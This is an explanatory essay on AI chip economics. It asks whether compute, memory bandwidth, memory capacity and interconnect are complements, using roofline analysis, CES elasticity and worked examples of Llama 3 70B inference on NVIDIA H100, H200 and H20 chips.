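# Are compute, memory and interconnect complements, and does the slowest-improving one pace effective AI compute?

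## The four hardware inputs and what it means for them to be complements

An AI chip uses four inputs at once: arithmetic, which multiplies and adds numbers; memory bandwidth, which carries those numbers to the arithmetic units; memory capacity, which holds them; and interconnect, which links chips together. These inputs have improved at different rates. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that 64-bit arithmetic speed on NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. How much that gap matters depends on whether more of one input can make up for less of another. If it can, chip designers can rely on whatever improves fastest. If it cannot, the inputs are what economists call complements, and, according to a claim associated with the economist William Baumol, the slowest-improving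 input takes a growing share of the cost and pulls overall growth towards its own rate.

Effective compute here means the rate at which hardware completes a stated workload, such as how many words per second it produces from a particular model. AI forecasters use the term differently, to mean the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A training method that reaches the same quality with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute in their sense, but not in the hardware sense, because the new method is a new workload. A faster program for the same model does increase it in the hardware sense, because the model and its output stay the same.

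### The inputs and their units

The unit of arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Datasheets give a chip's peak speed, which depends on how many bits each number takes up. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, the chip in the systems it is shipping in 2026, at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵) on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. The headline figure of 50 petaFLOP/s is for 4-bit numbers, with a pattern of zeros in the data that the chip can skip. Programs seldom reach the peak. *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter by Jacob Austin and colleagues in Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually reach at most 80 to 85 per cent of peak. The share of peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation.

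Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. In most AI chips, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. A Rubin GPU has eight HBM stacks, which together deliver 19.2 terabytes per second.

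Memory capacity is an amount, while the other inputs are rates, so a model either fits in memory or doesn't. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the weights of Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion learned parameters, at 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. That is more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100 and about half of the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin. As Ma and Patterson observe, capacity sets the minimum amount of hardware that can hold a model.

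Interconnect is faster within a rack than between racks. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs in the same rack, carries 3 terabytes a second per Rubin GPU, while the network between racks carries 0.45. A Rubin can therefore exchange data with its own memory about six times as fast as with other GPUs in its rack, and about forty times as fast as with GPUs in other racks. Links also have latency, the delay before a message arrives, which extra bandwidth does not shorten. Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than bandwidth when a group of chips serves a language model, because the chips exchange small messages very often.

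The H100 dates from 2022 and appears throughout the literature, so it is a useful second reference point. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists the NVLink figures for both generations.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (16-bit) | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB |
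| NVLink bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model uses these inputs differently in the two phases of answering a prompt. In the first phase, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) in one parallel pass, so each weight that the chip fetches from memory serves every token of the prompt. In the second, decode, it produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step, and a single request uses each weight only once per fetch. Patel and Singh call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound. Ma and Patterson agree, though they say only that prefill is "often" compute-bound.

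Decode has something else to read at every step: the KV cache. These are the keys and values, intermediate results of the model's attention mechanism, for all the tokens so far. The model stores them so as not to compute them again, which is already a trade of memory for arithmetic. For one request the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the leading 2 counts one key and one value. Patel and Singh work this out for Llama 3 70B as 1.3 gigabytes at a length of 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. For GPT-3, whose older attention design keeps many more key-value heads, a text of 128,000 tokens would need 618 gigabytes, against 350 for the weights. (GPT-3 could not in fact read a text that long; the figure illustrates the scaling.)

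Operators reduce the memory reads per token during decode by serving many requests together. The number of requests is the batch size; in training, the same term means the amount of data the model processes per weight update. With a batch of 32, one reading of the weights yields 32 tokens instead of one. However, each request has its own KV cache, so the cache bytes to read grow with the batch, and Patel and Singh point out that attention during decode stays memory-bound at any batch size.

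### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

What sorts programs into compute-bound and memory-bound is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs per byte it moves. Intensity multiplied by bandwidth gives the rate of arithmetic that the memory can keep supplied. The roofline model sets that rate beside the chip's peak and takes the lower:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

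For an H100 working in 16-bit numbers, two programs come out like this:

- At 50 FLOP per byte: 3.35 TB/s × 50 = 168 teraFLOP/s, or 17 per cent of peak. Memory-bound.
- At 500 FLOP per byte: 3.35 TB/s × 500 = 1,675 teraFLOP/s, which exceeds the peak of 989. Compute-bound.

The crossover lies at peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth, about 295 FLOP per byte here. Austin and colleagues turn this into a rule about batch size. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes to fetch, and each token in the batch requires two operations with it (a multiplication and an addition), so the intensity of a language model's big matrix multiplications roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. An H100 therefore needs a batch of close to 300 tokens per copy of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit, while a decode step for one user supplies only one token.

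*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) gave the model its name and its graph, on which the bandwidth limit rises as a slope until it meets the flat line of peak arithmetic. *Automatic Loop Kernel Analysis and Performance Modeling With Kerncraft* (2015) traces the underlying ideas to the 1980s. *Roofline* illustrates the graph with two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4, which fitted the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic, which moved the corner where the two limits meet from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program that did less than 1 FLOP per byte gained nothing from the extra arithmetic.

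NVIDIA made the opposite change to Rubin's datasheet, according to TechRadar's 2026 report *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. It quietly lowered the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, but left the headline arithmetic speed and memory capacity unchanged. Under the roofline model, the cut in memory bandwidth slows a program limited by that bandwidth by about 13 per cent and has no effect on one limited by arithmetic.

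Interconnect has its own roofline. How To Scale Your Model (Austin et al.) gives the example of a matrix multiplication split between two Google TPUs, each of which does half the work and then sends its partial sums to the other. Each chip performs 197 teraFLOP/s and the link carries 45 gigabytes per second, so arithmetic is the limit only if each chip does more than 4,377 FLOP per byte it sends. That requires the dimension along which the matrices are split to exceed 8,755. Batch size doesn't affect this threshold, because a larger batch increases the arithmetic and the traffic between the chips in the same proportion. A larger batch can relieve a shortage of memory bandwidth, but not a shortage of interconnect bandwidth in this setup.

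### Complements, substitutes and σ

Economists describe production with a function that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one readily makes up for less of the other, as gas and electricity do in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. The extreme case is the Leontief technology, after the economist Wassily Leontief, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. A plant with fifty car bodies and four hundred wheels makes fifty cars, and half the wheels go to waste. If a unit of output needs a₁ of one input and a₂ of another, and the producer has X₁ and X₂, then

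output = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂)

Most production is less rigid than this, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much less. If the price of bandwidth rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of arithmetic, a buyer who wants the same output at the lowest cost cuts the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic by σ per cent. Suppose the relative price of bandwidth doubles. If σ = 0, the buyer cannot change the ratio, so spending on bandwidth relative to arithmetic also doubles. If σ = 1/2, the buyer uses 29 per cent less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, but relative spending on bandwidth still rises by 41 per cent. If σ = 2, the ratio falls by 75 per cent and relative spending halves.

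Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1, which means that as one becomes scarcer and more expensive, its share of the budget grows. When σ is above 1, that share shrinks, and the inputs are gross substitutes. Gross complements can still replace each other to some extent, but replacing each further unit of one input takes more of the second, until even an unlimited supply of the second cannot raise output past a ceiling set by the first.

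In general σ can vary with the mix of inputs. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") keeps it the same everywhere:

output = (c₁X₁^ρ + c₂X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that weight the inputs. As ρ approaches minus infinity, σ approaches zero and the function approaches Leontief's.

### From running time to σ

σ follows from the roofline formulas in a few steps, though engineers who write about rooflines do not use this vocabulary. Each run of a fixed program needs an amount aᵢ of input i, such as a number of FLOP, bytes from memory or bytes over the links. The hardware supplies input i at the rate Xᵢ, so that input on its own would take aᵢ/Xᵢ seconds. If a whole run takes T seconds, output is 1/T runs per second.

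If the chip can fetch data, exchange data and calculate all at the same time, the run lasts as long as its slowest part:

T = max(a₁/X₁, a₂/X₂, …), so output = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂, …)

This is the Leontief function, with σ = 0. Dividing the roofline formula by the program's FLOP count gives runs per second as a Leontief function of two inputs.

If the chip has to do these things in turn, the times add up:

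T = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + …, so output = (a₁X₁⁻¹ + a₂X₂⁻¹ + …)⁻¹

This is a CES function with ρ = −1, and so σ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

A program with 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of memory traffic shows the difference:

| | Overlapped | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 10 ms | 16 ms |
| Twice the arithmetic speed | 10 ms | 13 ms |
| Twice the bandwidth | 6 ms | 11 ms |
| Unlimited arithmetic speed | 10 ms | 10 ms |

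Faster arithmetic slightly shortens the sequential version's run time and leaves the overlapped version's unchanged. However fast the arithmetic gets, neither can take less than 10 milliseconds.

Real programs fall somewhere between the columns. *ThunderKittens* (2024), a paper on writing fast GPU programs, places a program's actual running time between the time of its slowest part and the sum of all its parts' times. A convenient formula for this range raises each part's time to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the sum, and a very large p gives the maximum. In this formula σ is 1/(1 + p), so p = 2 gives one third. Austin and colleagues say that engineers can usually get close to full overlap, which would put σ for a well-tuned step nearer to 0 than to 1/2.

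The inputs can substitute for each other slightly more across a whole job than within a single step. If a request's prefill is limited by arithmetic and its decode by memory bandwidth, the request takes the prefill's arithmetic time plus the decode's memory time, even with perfect overlap within each phase. Speeding up either input shortens the request, and σ is again 1/2. With two inputs, adding more such steps never raises σ above 1/2.

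Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the two extremes experimentally in *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?*. Tensor cores are units for matrix arithmetic inside NVIDIA's GPUs. In double precision, their peak speed is about twice that of the ordinary cores, and both use the same memory. By the formulas, a memory-bound program gains nothing from tensor cores if arithmetic and memory access fully overlap, and speeds up by a factor of less than 1.33 if they don't overlap at all. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a speedup of less than 2 without overlap, and less than 1.05 for multiplying a matrix by a vector on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100. They then ran three kinds of memory-bound program, two on both an A100 and a GH200 (a later chip of the H100's generation) and the third on the A100 alone. The tensor-core versions were usually slower than the ordinary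 ones. Different people had written the competing programs, so some of the difference reflects how well each was written, but doubling the peak arithmetic speed did not make up for limited memory bandwidth.

Memory capacity and latency need separate treatment because neither is a throughput. A fixed program needs a certain amount of memory and leaves any extra unused, so the requirement is as rigid as Leontief's fixed proportions. Latency adds a delay to every message that more bandwidth cannot remove.

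### How substitution can get past one half

So far the requirements aᵢ have been held fixed, but in practice programmers can change them. Suppose a programmer rewrites the program from the table to do 50% more arithmetic but move half as many bytes. On the original chip, arithmetic time rises from 6 to 9 milliseconds and memory time falls from 10 to 5, so with full overlap the program takes 9 milliseconds instead of 10. On the chip with twice the arithmetic speed, the old version still takes 10 milliseconds, while the new one takes 5 because it can use the extra arithmetic speed to make up for limited bandwidth. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, makes this kind of trade. Williams and colleagues had already noted that intensity is not really fixed, since a programmer can reduce traffic to main memory by making better use of the caches, the small fast memories on the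 chip itself. With enough versions of a program to choose from, σ could rise well above 1/2, perhaps above 1, but no formula can predict how far because that depends on what programmers invent.

Chip designers have some of the same freedom. A larger cache keeps more traffic away from main memory, so silicon area replaces HBM bandwidth. Designers can also vary the proportions, as Google did in 2026 when it split its eighth-generation TPU into a training chip and a serving chip. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the training chip, TPU 8t, has 12.6 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic, 216 gigabytes of HBM and 6.5 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The serving chip, TPU 8i, has less arithmetic (10.1 petaFLOP/s) but more HBM (288 gigabytes), more bandwidth (8.6 terabytes a second) and three times the on-chip cache. Tom's Hardware's *Google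 splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* adds that the 8t has 11.5 per cent less bandwidth than the chip it replaces, a concession to cost and manufacturing yield.

Chips that offer the inputs in different proportions do not by themselves raise σ. A buyer who matches the chip to the program wastes less, but the program still needs the same amount of each input. The same is true when operators run prefill and decode on separate servers, as Ma and Patterson say they often do, and buy a different kind of chip for each. This flexibility does make a mismatch less wasteful, because an operator whose fleet has the wrong mix for one workload can move that workload to other machines or use the idle input for other work.

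Evidence on whether the inputs are complements therefore comes at three levels. Running the same program on different chips tests the fixed-program result, where σ should stay between 0 and 1/2. Programs that engineers rewrote to need less of some input show how much a program's requirements can change. New chip designs and purchasing decisions show how producers and buyers respond once a shortage has lasted long enough to affect their plans. An answer at one level need not hold at the next. Baumol's claim is about growth over many years, so it depends on σ after programs, chips and fleets have all had time to adjust.

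## Serving one language model on one chip: which input runs out first

Llama 3 70B running on a single H100 is a convenient example because Meta has published the model's layout, and it is simple enough to work through by hand, though stronger models exist. The model is dense, so it uses every weight for every token. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. The weights fit on the chip at 8 bits each, when they take up 70 gigabytes, but not at 16 bits.

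The example uses the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, its 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists that speed as 3,958 teraFLOP/s for data with a pattern of zeros and half that, about 1,979, for data without it. The times below are best cases because they assume that the chip reaches its peak speeds and fully overlaps arithmetic with memory traffic.

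### Decode and prefill

To produce one token for one request, the chip reads every weight once and performs two operations with it:

- Memory: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 ms
- Arithmetic: 140 gigaFLOP ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s = 0.07 ms

The chip therefore generates about 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would leave the rate at 48, while doubling the memory bandwidth would raise it to 96.

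Ignoring the KV cache, each additional request in a batch adds about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic and no memory traffic. Arithmetic therefore takes as long as reading the weights, 20.9 milliseconds, at a batch of about 295 requests (20.9 ÷ 0.0707). This matches the roofline's crossover for 16-bit numbers, because halving the bytes per weight also doubles the peak arithmetic rate. At that batch size, the chip would produce about 14,000 tokens per second, and each user would still get about 48 per second.

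Prefill reaches this balance without any batching. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, reading the weights still takes 20.9 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 620, including about 45 for attention. Arithmetic is the limit for any prompt longer than about 300 tokens. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *FengHuang* that decode in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill.

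Decode usually takes up most of a request's time. With an 8,192-token prompt and a 500-token answer, prefill takes 0.6 seconds and decode takes about 11. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would shorten the request by about 3 per cent, while doubling its memory bandwidth would shorten it by nearly half.

### The KV cache uses up the memory

The batch of 295 is out of reach because each request also needs memory for its KV cache. At 16 bits per number, one token of Llama 3 70B takes up

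2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes

A request of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 2.7 gigabytes. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free, which is enough for three such requests. A batch of 295 would need about 790 gigabytes for its caches alone, ten times the chip's memory. The serving software needs working memory too, and vLLM, a widely used serving program, sets aside 10 per cent of the GPU's memory for this by default, according to *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025). That would leave 2 gigabytes, too little for even one of these requests.

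*TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that memory capacity caps the throughput that batching can reach. How soon batching reaches that cap depends on the length of the requests.

| Work on one H100 | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request of 8,192 tokens | 21.7 ms | 0.08 ms | 46 |
| Decode, 3 requests of 8,192 tokens | 23.3 ms | 0.24 ms | 129 |
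| Decode, 30 requests of 1,000 tokens | 23.8 ms | 2.2 ms | 1,260 |
| Decode, 400 requests of 75 tokens | 23.8 ms | 28 ms | 14,100 |
| Prefill, 1 prompt of 8,192 tokens | 21.7 ms | 620 ms | 13,100 |

Memory is almost full in the second, third and fourth rows. Arithmetic becomes the limit in decode only if requests are short enough for many more to fit in memory, under about 90 tokens each, and few real conversations are that short.

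In the second row, with three long requests, doubling different inputs has very different effects on throughput. Doubling the arithmetic speed would leave it at 129 tokens per second, while doubling the bandwidth would raise it to 258. Doubling the memory capacity alone would raise it to about 700, because 33 requests would then fit instead of three, though each user's tokens would arrive at half the speed. A second H100 would double all three inputs and raise throughput to about 1,400 tokens per second, eleven times the original, if communication between the chips took no time.

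For a fixed batch, extra memory is useless, as in the Leontief case. Once the operator can enlarge the batch, though, memory can partly stand in for bandwidth. Let C be the memory capacity, W the size of the weights, k the size of one request's cache and β the bandwidth. If requests fill the memory, there are (C − W)/k of them, and each decode step reads the full C bytes in C/β seconds, so

tokens per second = β × (C − W) / (k × C)

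On an H100 with this model, 1 per cent more memory capacity raises output by about 7 per cent, and 1 per cent more bandwidth raises it by 1 per cent. The two gains are equal when the memory is twice the size of the weights, here 140 gigabytes (about what the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, provides). Above that size, the same percentage increase in bandwidth raises output more. As memory grows, output approaches a ceiling of β/k, or about 1,250 tokens per second for requests of 8,192 tokens.

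This formula gives σ = 1/2 exactly, at every mix of bandwidth and capacity. The two are therefore gross complements in serving, with the same elasticity as two inputs whose times add up. The formula assumes that operators care only about total throughput and that enough requests are waiting to fill the memory.

Operators can also put part of the weights or cache in the host computer's ordinary memory. *DAK* (Lin, Guo and Lin, 2026) describes software that does this on NVIDIA's GH200, where the link between the GPU and the host's memory carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. The software reads both memories at once, and it achieved up to three times the throughput of earlier systems, which copy the data into HBM first. In the 23 milliseconds of a decode step, such a link could deliver about 10 gigabytes, or the caches of three more requests. A fast link can therefore make up for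 some missing HBM capacity, but beyond those few requests it slows every step.

### Why larger batches do not rescue attention

Even with unlimited memory capacity, a batch of 295 long requests would not keep the arithmetic units busy, because the chip must read a separate cache for each request. Each added request of 8,192 tokens takes 0.80 milliseconds of cache reading and only 0.08 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading memory takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size. Arithmetic can take as long as reading memory only if the requests are shorter than about 730 tokens.

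Attention's low arithmetic intensity explains this. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight query heads share one key-value head, so each number the chip reads from the cache serves eight heads. With a 16-bit cache, attention therefore performs 8 FLOP per byte read at any batch size, while the H100 needs hundreds to keep its compute units busy.

Recasens and his co-authors measured the effect by running vLLM on an H100 with 64 gigabytes of memory. They used models small enough to leave room for very large batches: OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, older open models from Meta, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the profiling runs, they gave each request 161 tokens of input and 338 of output, the averages in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. OPT-2.7B produced 225 tokens per second at batch 1 and 7,607 at batch 256, a 33.8-fold increase where perfect scaling would have given a 256-fold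 one.

Profiling showed that throughput levels off at large batches because memory bandwidth runs out, not arithmetic, as some earlier studies had assumed. The arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications rose with the batch, but that of attention stayed between 0.5 and 1 FLOP per byte, lower than Llama 3's because these models' heads do not share keys and values. At the largest batches, attention used 93 to 96 per cent of the memory bandwidth and less than 4 per cent of peak single-precision arithmetic, and it spent over half of its cycles waiting for data. In OPT-1.3B, attention's share of a decode step grew from about 5 per cent to over 40 per cent as the batch grew.

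Bandwidth explains only part of the plateau. Averaged over all of decode, OPT-1.3B used only 48 per cent of the read bandwidth, partly because the GPU sat idle while the host's processor prepared the next step. These waits took up to 30 per cent of the time at a batch of 512. When Recasens and colleagues ran two copies of the model at once on the GPU, throughput rose by 34 per cent over a single copy at its largest batch, mainly because one copy could work while the other waited for the processor.

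The models also differed in what limited their throughput. OPT-1.3B came close to its maximum throughput with 40 per cent of its cache space, so extra memory would have increased it little. Llama 2 13B filled the memory at a batch size of 80 while its throughput was still rising. Memory limits Llama 3 70B on an 80-gigabyte chip even more.

### Latency targets and groups of chips

Users also care how quickly each token arrives, and the limit on time per token affects which input binds. A decode step for Llama 3 70B takes at least 20.9 milliseconds on one H100, and 23.9 when the memory is full. This leads to different outcomes for different targets:

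- Under 20.9 ms per token: a single H100 cannot meet the target even for one user, because it lacks bandwidth.
- Between 20.9 and 23.9 ms: bandwidth limits the batch before the memory is full.
- Over 23.9 ms: the memory fills up first, and capacity limits the batch.

A dense model can use only as much memory as the chip can read within the target time per token. If that target is 50 milliseconds, an H100 could read 167 gigabytes, about twice what it holds. At that target, a chip with the same bandwidth would gain nothing from memory beyond 167 gigabytes.

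A target under 20.9 milliseconds per token requires several chips that each hold and read part of every weight matrix. Interconnect then also affects speed, because the chips have to combine their partial results several times per token. *LIMINAL* (Davies et al., 2025) estimates the limits of such systems with formulas for each model's arithmetic, memory traffic and communication. The paper assumes 8-bit weights and caches, and its standard chip is a hypothetical accelerator with HBM3, the memory generation of the H100.

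For one user of Llama 3 70B with a context of 4,000 tokens, the calculated speed is 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and about 2,100 on 128. Going from 8 to 128 chips multiplies the total bandwidth by 16 but the speed by only 4.3, because adding chips leaves each one fewer weights to read but does not shorten the delay each time they synchronise.

To separate the two effects, they set the 128-chip system's synchronisation delay to 200 nanoseconds and raised each chip's memory bandwidth from 4 to 120 terabytes per second. The first doubling or quadrupling brought very large gains, which then tapered off as communication took up a growing share of the time. They then varied the delay between 200 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds. Shortening it mattered more when the memory was faster, which is how complements behave. With about ten times the bandwidth of HBM3, the delay became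 one of the main determinants of speed.

Arithmetic was seldom the limit. At small batches the designs used at most 1 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, and only a few combinations with large batches, such as DeepSeek-V3 with short contexts, used all of it. Batching still helped greatly where memory allowed it. For Llama 3 70B with a 4,000-token context, it raised the system's output per watt almost 30-fold, while each user's speed fell from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second. Longer contexts reduce that benefit. For a batch of 32, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the memory needed by ten and cuts arithmetic intensity from 59 to 20 FLOP per byte.

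These are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. Davies and colleagues report an average error of 7.6 per cent for language models running on existing hardware, but the first version of their paper includes much larger gaps. For a single matrix-vector multiplication on an H100, their model predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736 microseconds. They attribute the gap to software, including delays in launching each operation and poor data prefetching. For Llama 70B, their model predicted 1,053 tokens per second, while a detailed simulator of an unnamed commercial chip gave 463.

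Careful programming can close much of such a gap. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) describes a hand-tuned program that reached about 90 per cent of the bandwidth-limited decode speed with a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. An H100 also needs good software to approach the 48 tokens per second calculated above.

### Mixture-of-experts models and other trends

Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts in most layers and uses 8 of them per token, plus one that every token shares. Li and colleagues note that up to 95 per cent of its parameters are inactive during inference.

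Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic, and it saves memory bandwidth when there is only one request. All the experts must still fit in memory, because any token may be routed to any of them. At 8 bits, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, so they need at least nine H100s.

Batching also works less well. If the router picks experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 64 per cent of the experts in a layer, and each of those processes between one and two tokens on average. The chips therefore read most of the weights but do little computation with them. Davies and his co-authors calculate an intensity of 7.7 FLOP per byte for DeepSeek-V3 at a batch of 32 and a context of 1,000 tokens, compared with 59 for Llama 3 70B. The system would have to process about 9,400 tokens at once for each expert to receive an average of 295, the batch size that balanced the dense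 model. That is easier for DeepSeek-V3 than for most models because it compresses its KV cache, but it still requires many chips.

According to *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for adding flash memory to GPUs, systems that spread a model over extra GPUs only for their memory capacity lose performance to communication, synchronisation and uneven load. Uneven routing is the main cause of the synchronisation losses, because a layer is finished only when its busiest expert is. In the LIMINAL model, with random routing and a batch of 64, the busiest expert in DeepSeek-V3 has three times the average load.

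Ma and Patterson list the inputs that each trend in language models strains during decode. In their table, "primary" marks a main bottleneck, and "derived" marks a strain on interconnect caused by the model needing more memory and therefore more chips.

| | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect latency | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional decode | | primary | primary | |
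| Mixture of experts | primary | primary | primary | |
| Reasoning models | primary | primary | derived | |
| Images, audio and video | primary | primary | derived | |
| Long context | primary | primary | derived | |
| Retrieval of documents | primary | primary | derived | |
| Diffusion | | | | primary |

Reasoning models lengthen the KV cache by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer, and retrieval lengthens it by adding documents to the prompt. Diffusion models, by contrast, generate all the tokens together and refine them over several passes, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads.

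The table records the judgement of two experienced chip designers, not measurements. It leaves capacity blank for conventional decode, although capacity limits the batch to three in the worked example. The blank makes sense if the operator has already bought enough chips to hold the model and its caches, in which case the capacity shortage has led to a larger system that depends more on interconnect. The table also omits prefill, where long prompts add a lot of arithmetic. But Li and colleagues find that sparser models are bringing prefill closer to being memory-bound, because each expert processes only a fraction of the prompt's tokens.

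## H100, H200 and H20: chips that differ mainly in compute or memory

NVIDIA's H100, H200 and H20 share the Hopper architecture but have different proportions of arithmetic and memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, has slightly better memory than the H100 but only 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed. Comparing the three comes close to an experiment on the mix of compute and memory, though not a clean one, because NVIDIA changed memory bandwidth and capacity together each time.

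| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The H100 and H200 figures come from NVIDIA, and their arithmetic speeds are again for data without a pattern of zeros. The H20's arithmetic speeds come from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a report on serving DeepSeek-R1 with H20s. The rest of the H20 column comes from Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*.

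Press tables sometimes get the H100's 16-bit speed wrong. Tom's Hardware lists 495 teraFLOP/s, which is the chip's speed in the TF32 number format, instead of 989. The error makes the H20 look 3.3 times slower than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, when it is actually 6.7 times slower.

### More memory: from H100 to H200

The table below extends the earlier Llama 3 70B calculation, with 8-bit weights and best-case speeds, to all three chips. Decode speeds are total tokens per second, with the number of requests in brackets. Requests are 8,192 tokens long except in the last row.

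| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, one chip | 0.62 s | 0.62 s | 4.1 s |
| Decode, one chip, one request | 46 | 66 | 55 |
| Decode, one chip, memory full | 129 (3) | 893 (26) | 382 (9) |
| Decode, eight chips sharing one model | 8,900 (212) | 13,400 (394) | 10,800 (260) |
| The same, with 1,000-token requests | 73,000 | 110,000 | 17,000 |

Replacing one H100 with one H200 raises throughput almost sevenfold, although memory capacity rises by only 76 per cent and memory bandwidth by 43 per cent. The model's weights nearly fill the H100's memory, so the space left for KV caches grows from 10 gigabytes to 71. The extra capacity alone would raise throughput from about 130 to about 620 tokens per second, and the extra bandwidth alone would raise it to about 185.

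When eight chips share the model, the H200's advantage falls to about 1.5 times, nearly all of it due to bandwidth. Eight H100s that each run their own copy use 560 of their 640 gigabytes for weights. If they split a single copy, the weights take 70 gigabytes and leave 570 for caches. Eight H200s that each hold a full copy have almost the same total cache space, 568 gigabytes.

Interconnect makes this sharing possible, because the chips have to combine partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per decode step. With 212 requests, the transfers take about 2 milliseconds per step over NVLink. Each exchange also adds latency, which Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured at about 33 microseconds on a cluster of H20s. Most of that was software overhead, and Liu estimates about 10 microseconds with well-tuned software. If neither the transfers nor the latency overlaps with other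 work, eight pooled H100s produce between 6,800 and 7,700 tokens per second instead of 8,900. Eight separate H200s would produce about 7,100, so in this example fast links can replace the H200's extra memory.

Pooling works well for Llama 3 because each of the eight chips can store the cache of one key-value head. DeepSeek's recent models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which keeps one compressed cache for all the heads, so a chip that handles only some of the heads still needs the whole cache. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20s, Liu calculates that about 70 requests of 8,192 tokens fit if the chips divide attention by heads, and about 644 fit if each chip handles attention for its own requests.

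NVIDIA's published speed-ups show the same pattern, but with a much smaller gain on a single chip. NVIDIA reports that the H200 is 1.9 times as fast as the H100 for Llama 2 70B on one chip, and 1.6 times as fast for GPT-3 on eight. These are NVIDIA's preliminary figures, not results from MLPerf, the industry's shared benchmark.

The single-chip figure is well below the calculated sevenfold gain, but NVIDIA used a different workload, with 2,048 tokens of input and only 128 of output. It also ran 8 requests at once on the H100 and 32 on the H200. By the same formulas, decode alone would be 4.7 times as fast on the H200. Prefill would be no faster, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, so four times as many prompts would take four times as long. For both phases together, the formulas predict a 2.3-fold gain if prefill runs at peak arithmetic speed, or 1.9-fold if it reaches 60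 per cent of peak. The 60 per cent is a guess that happens to fit NVIDIA's figure, so the match does not test the formulas.

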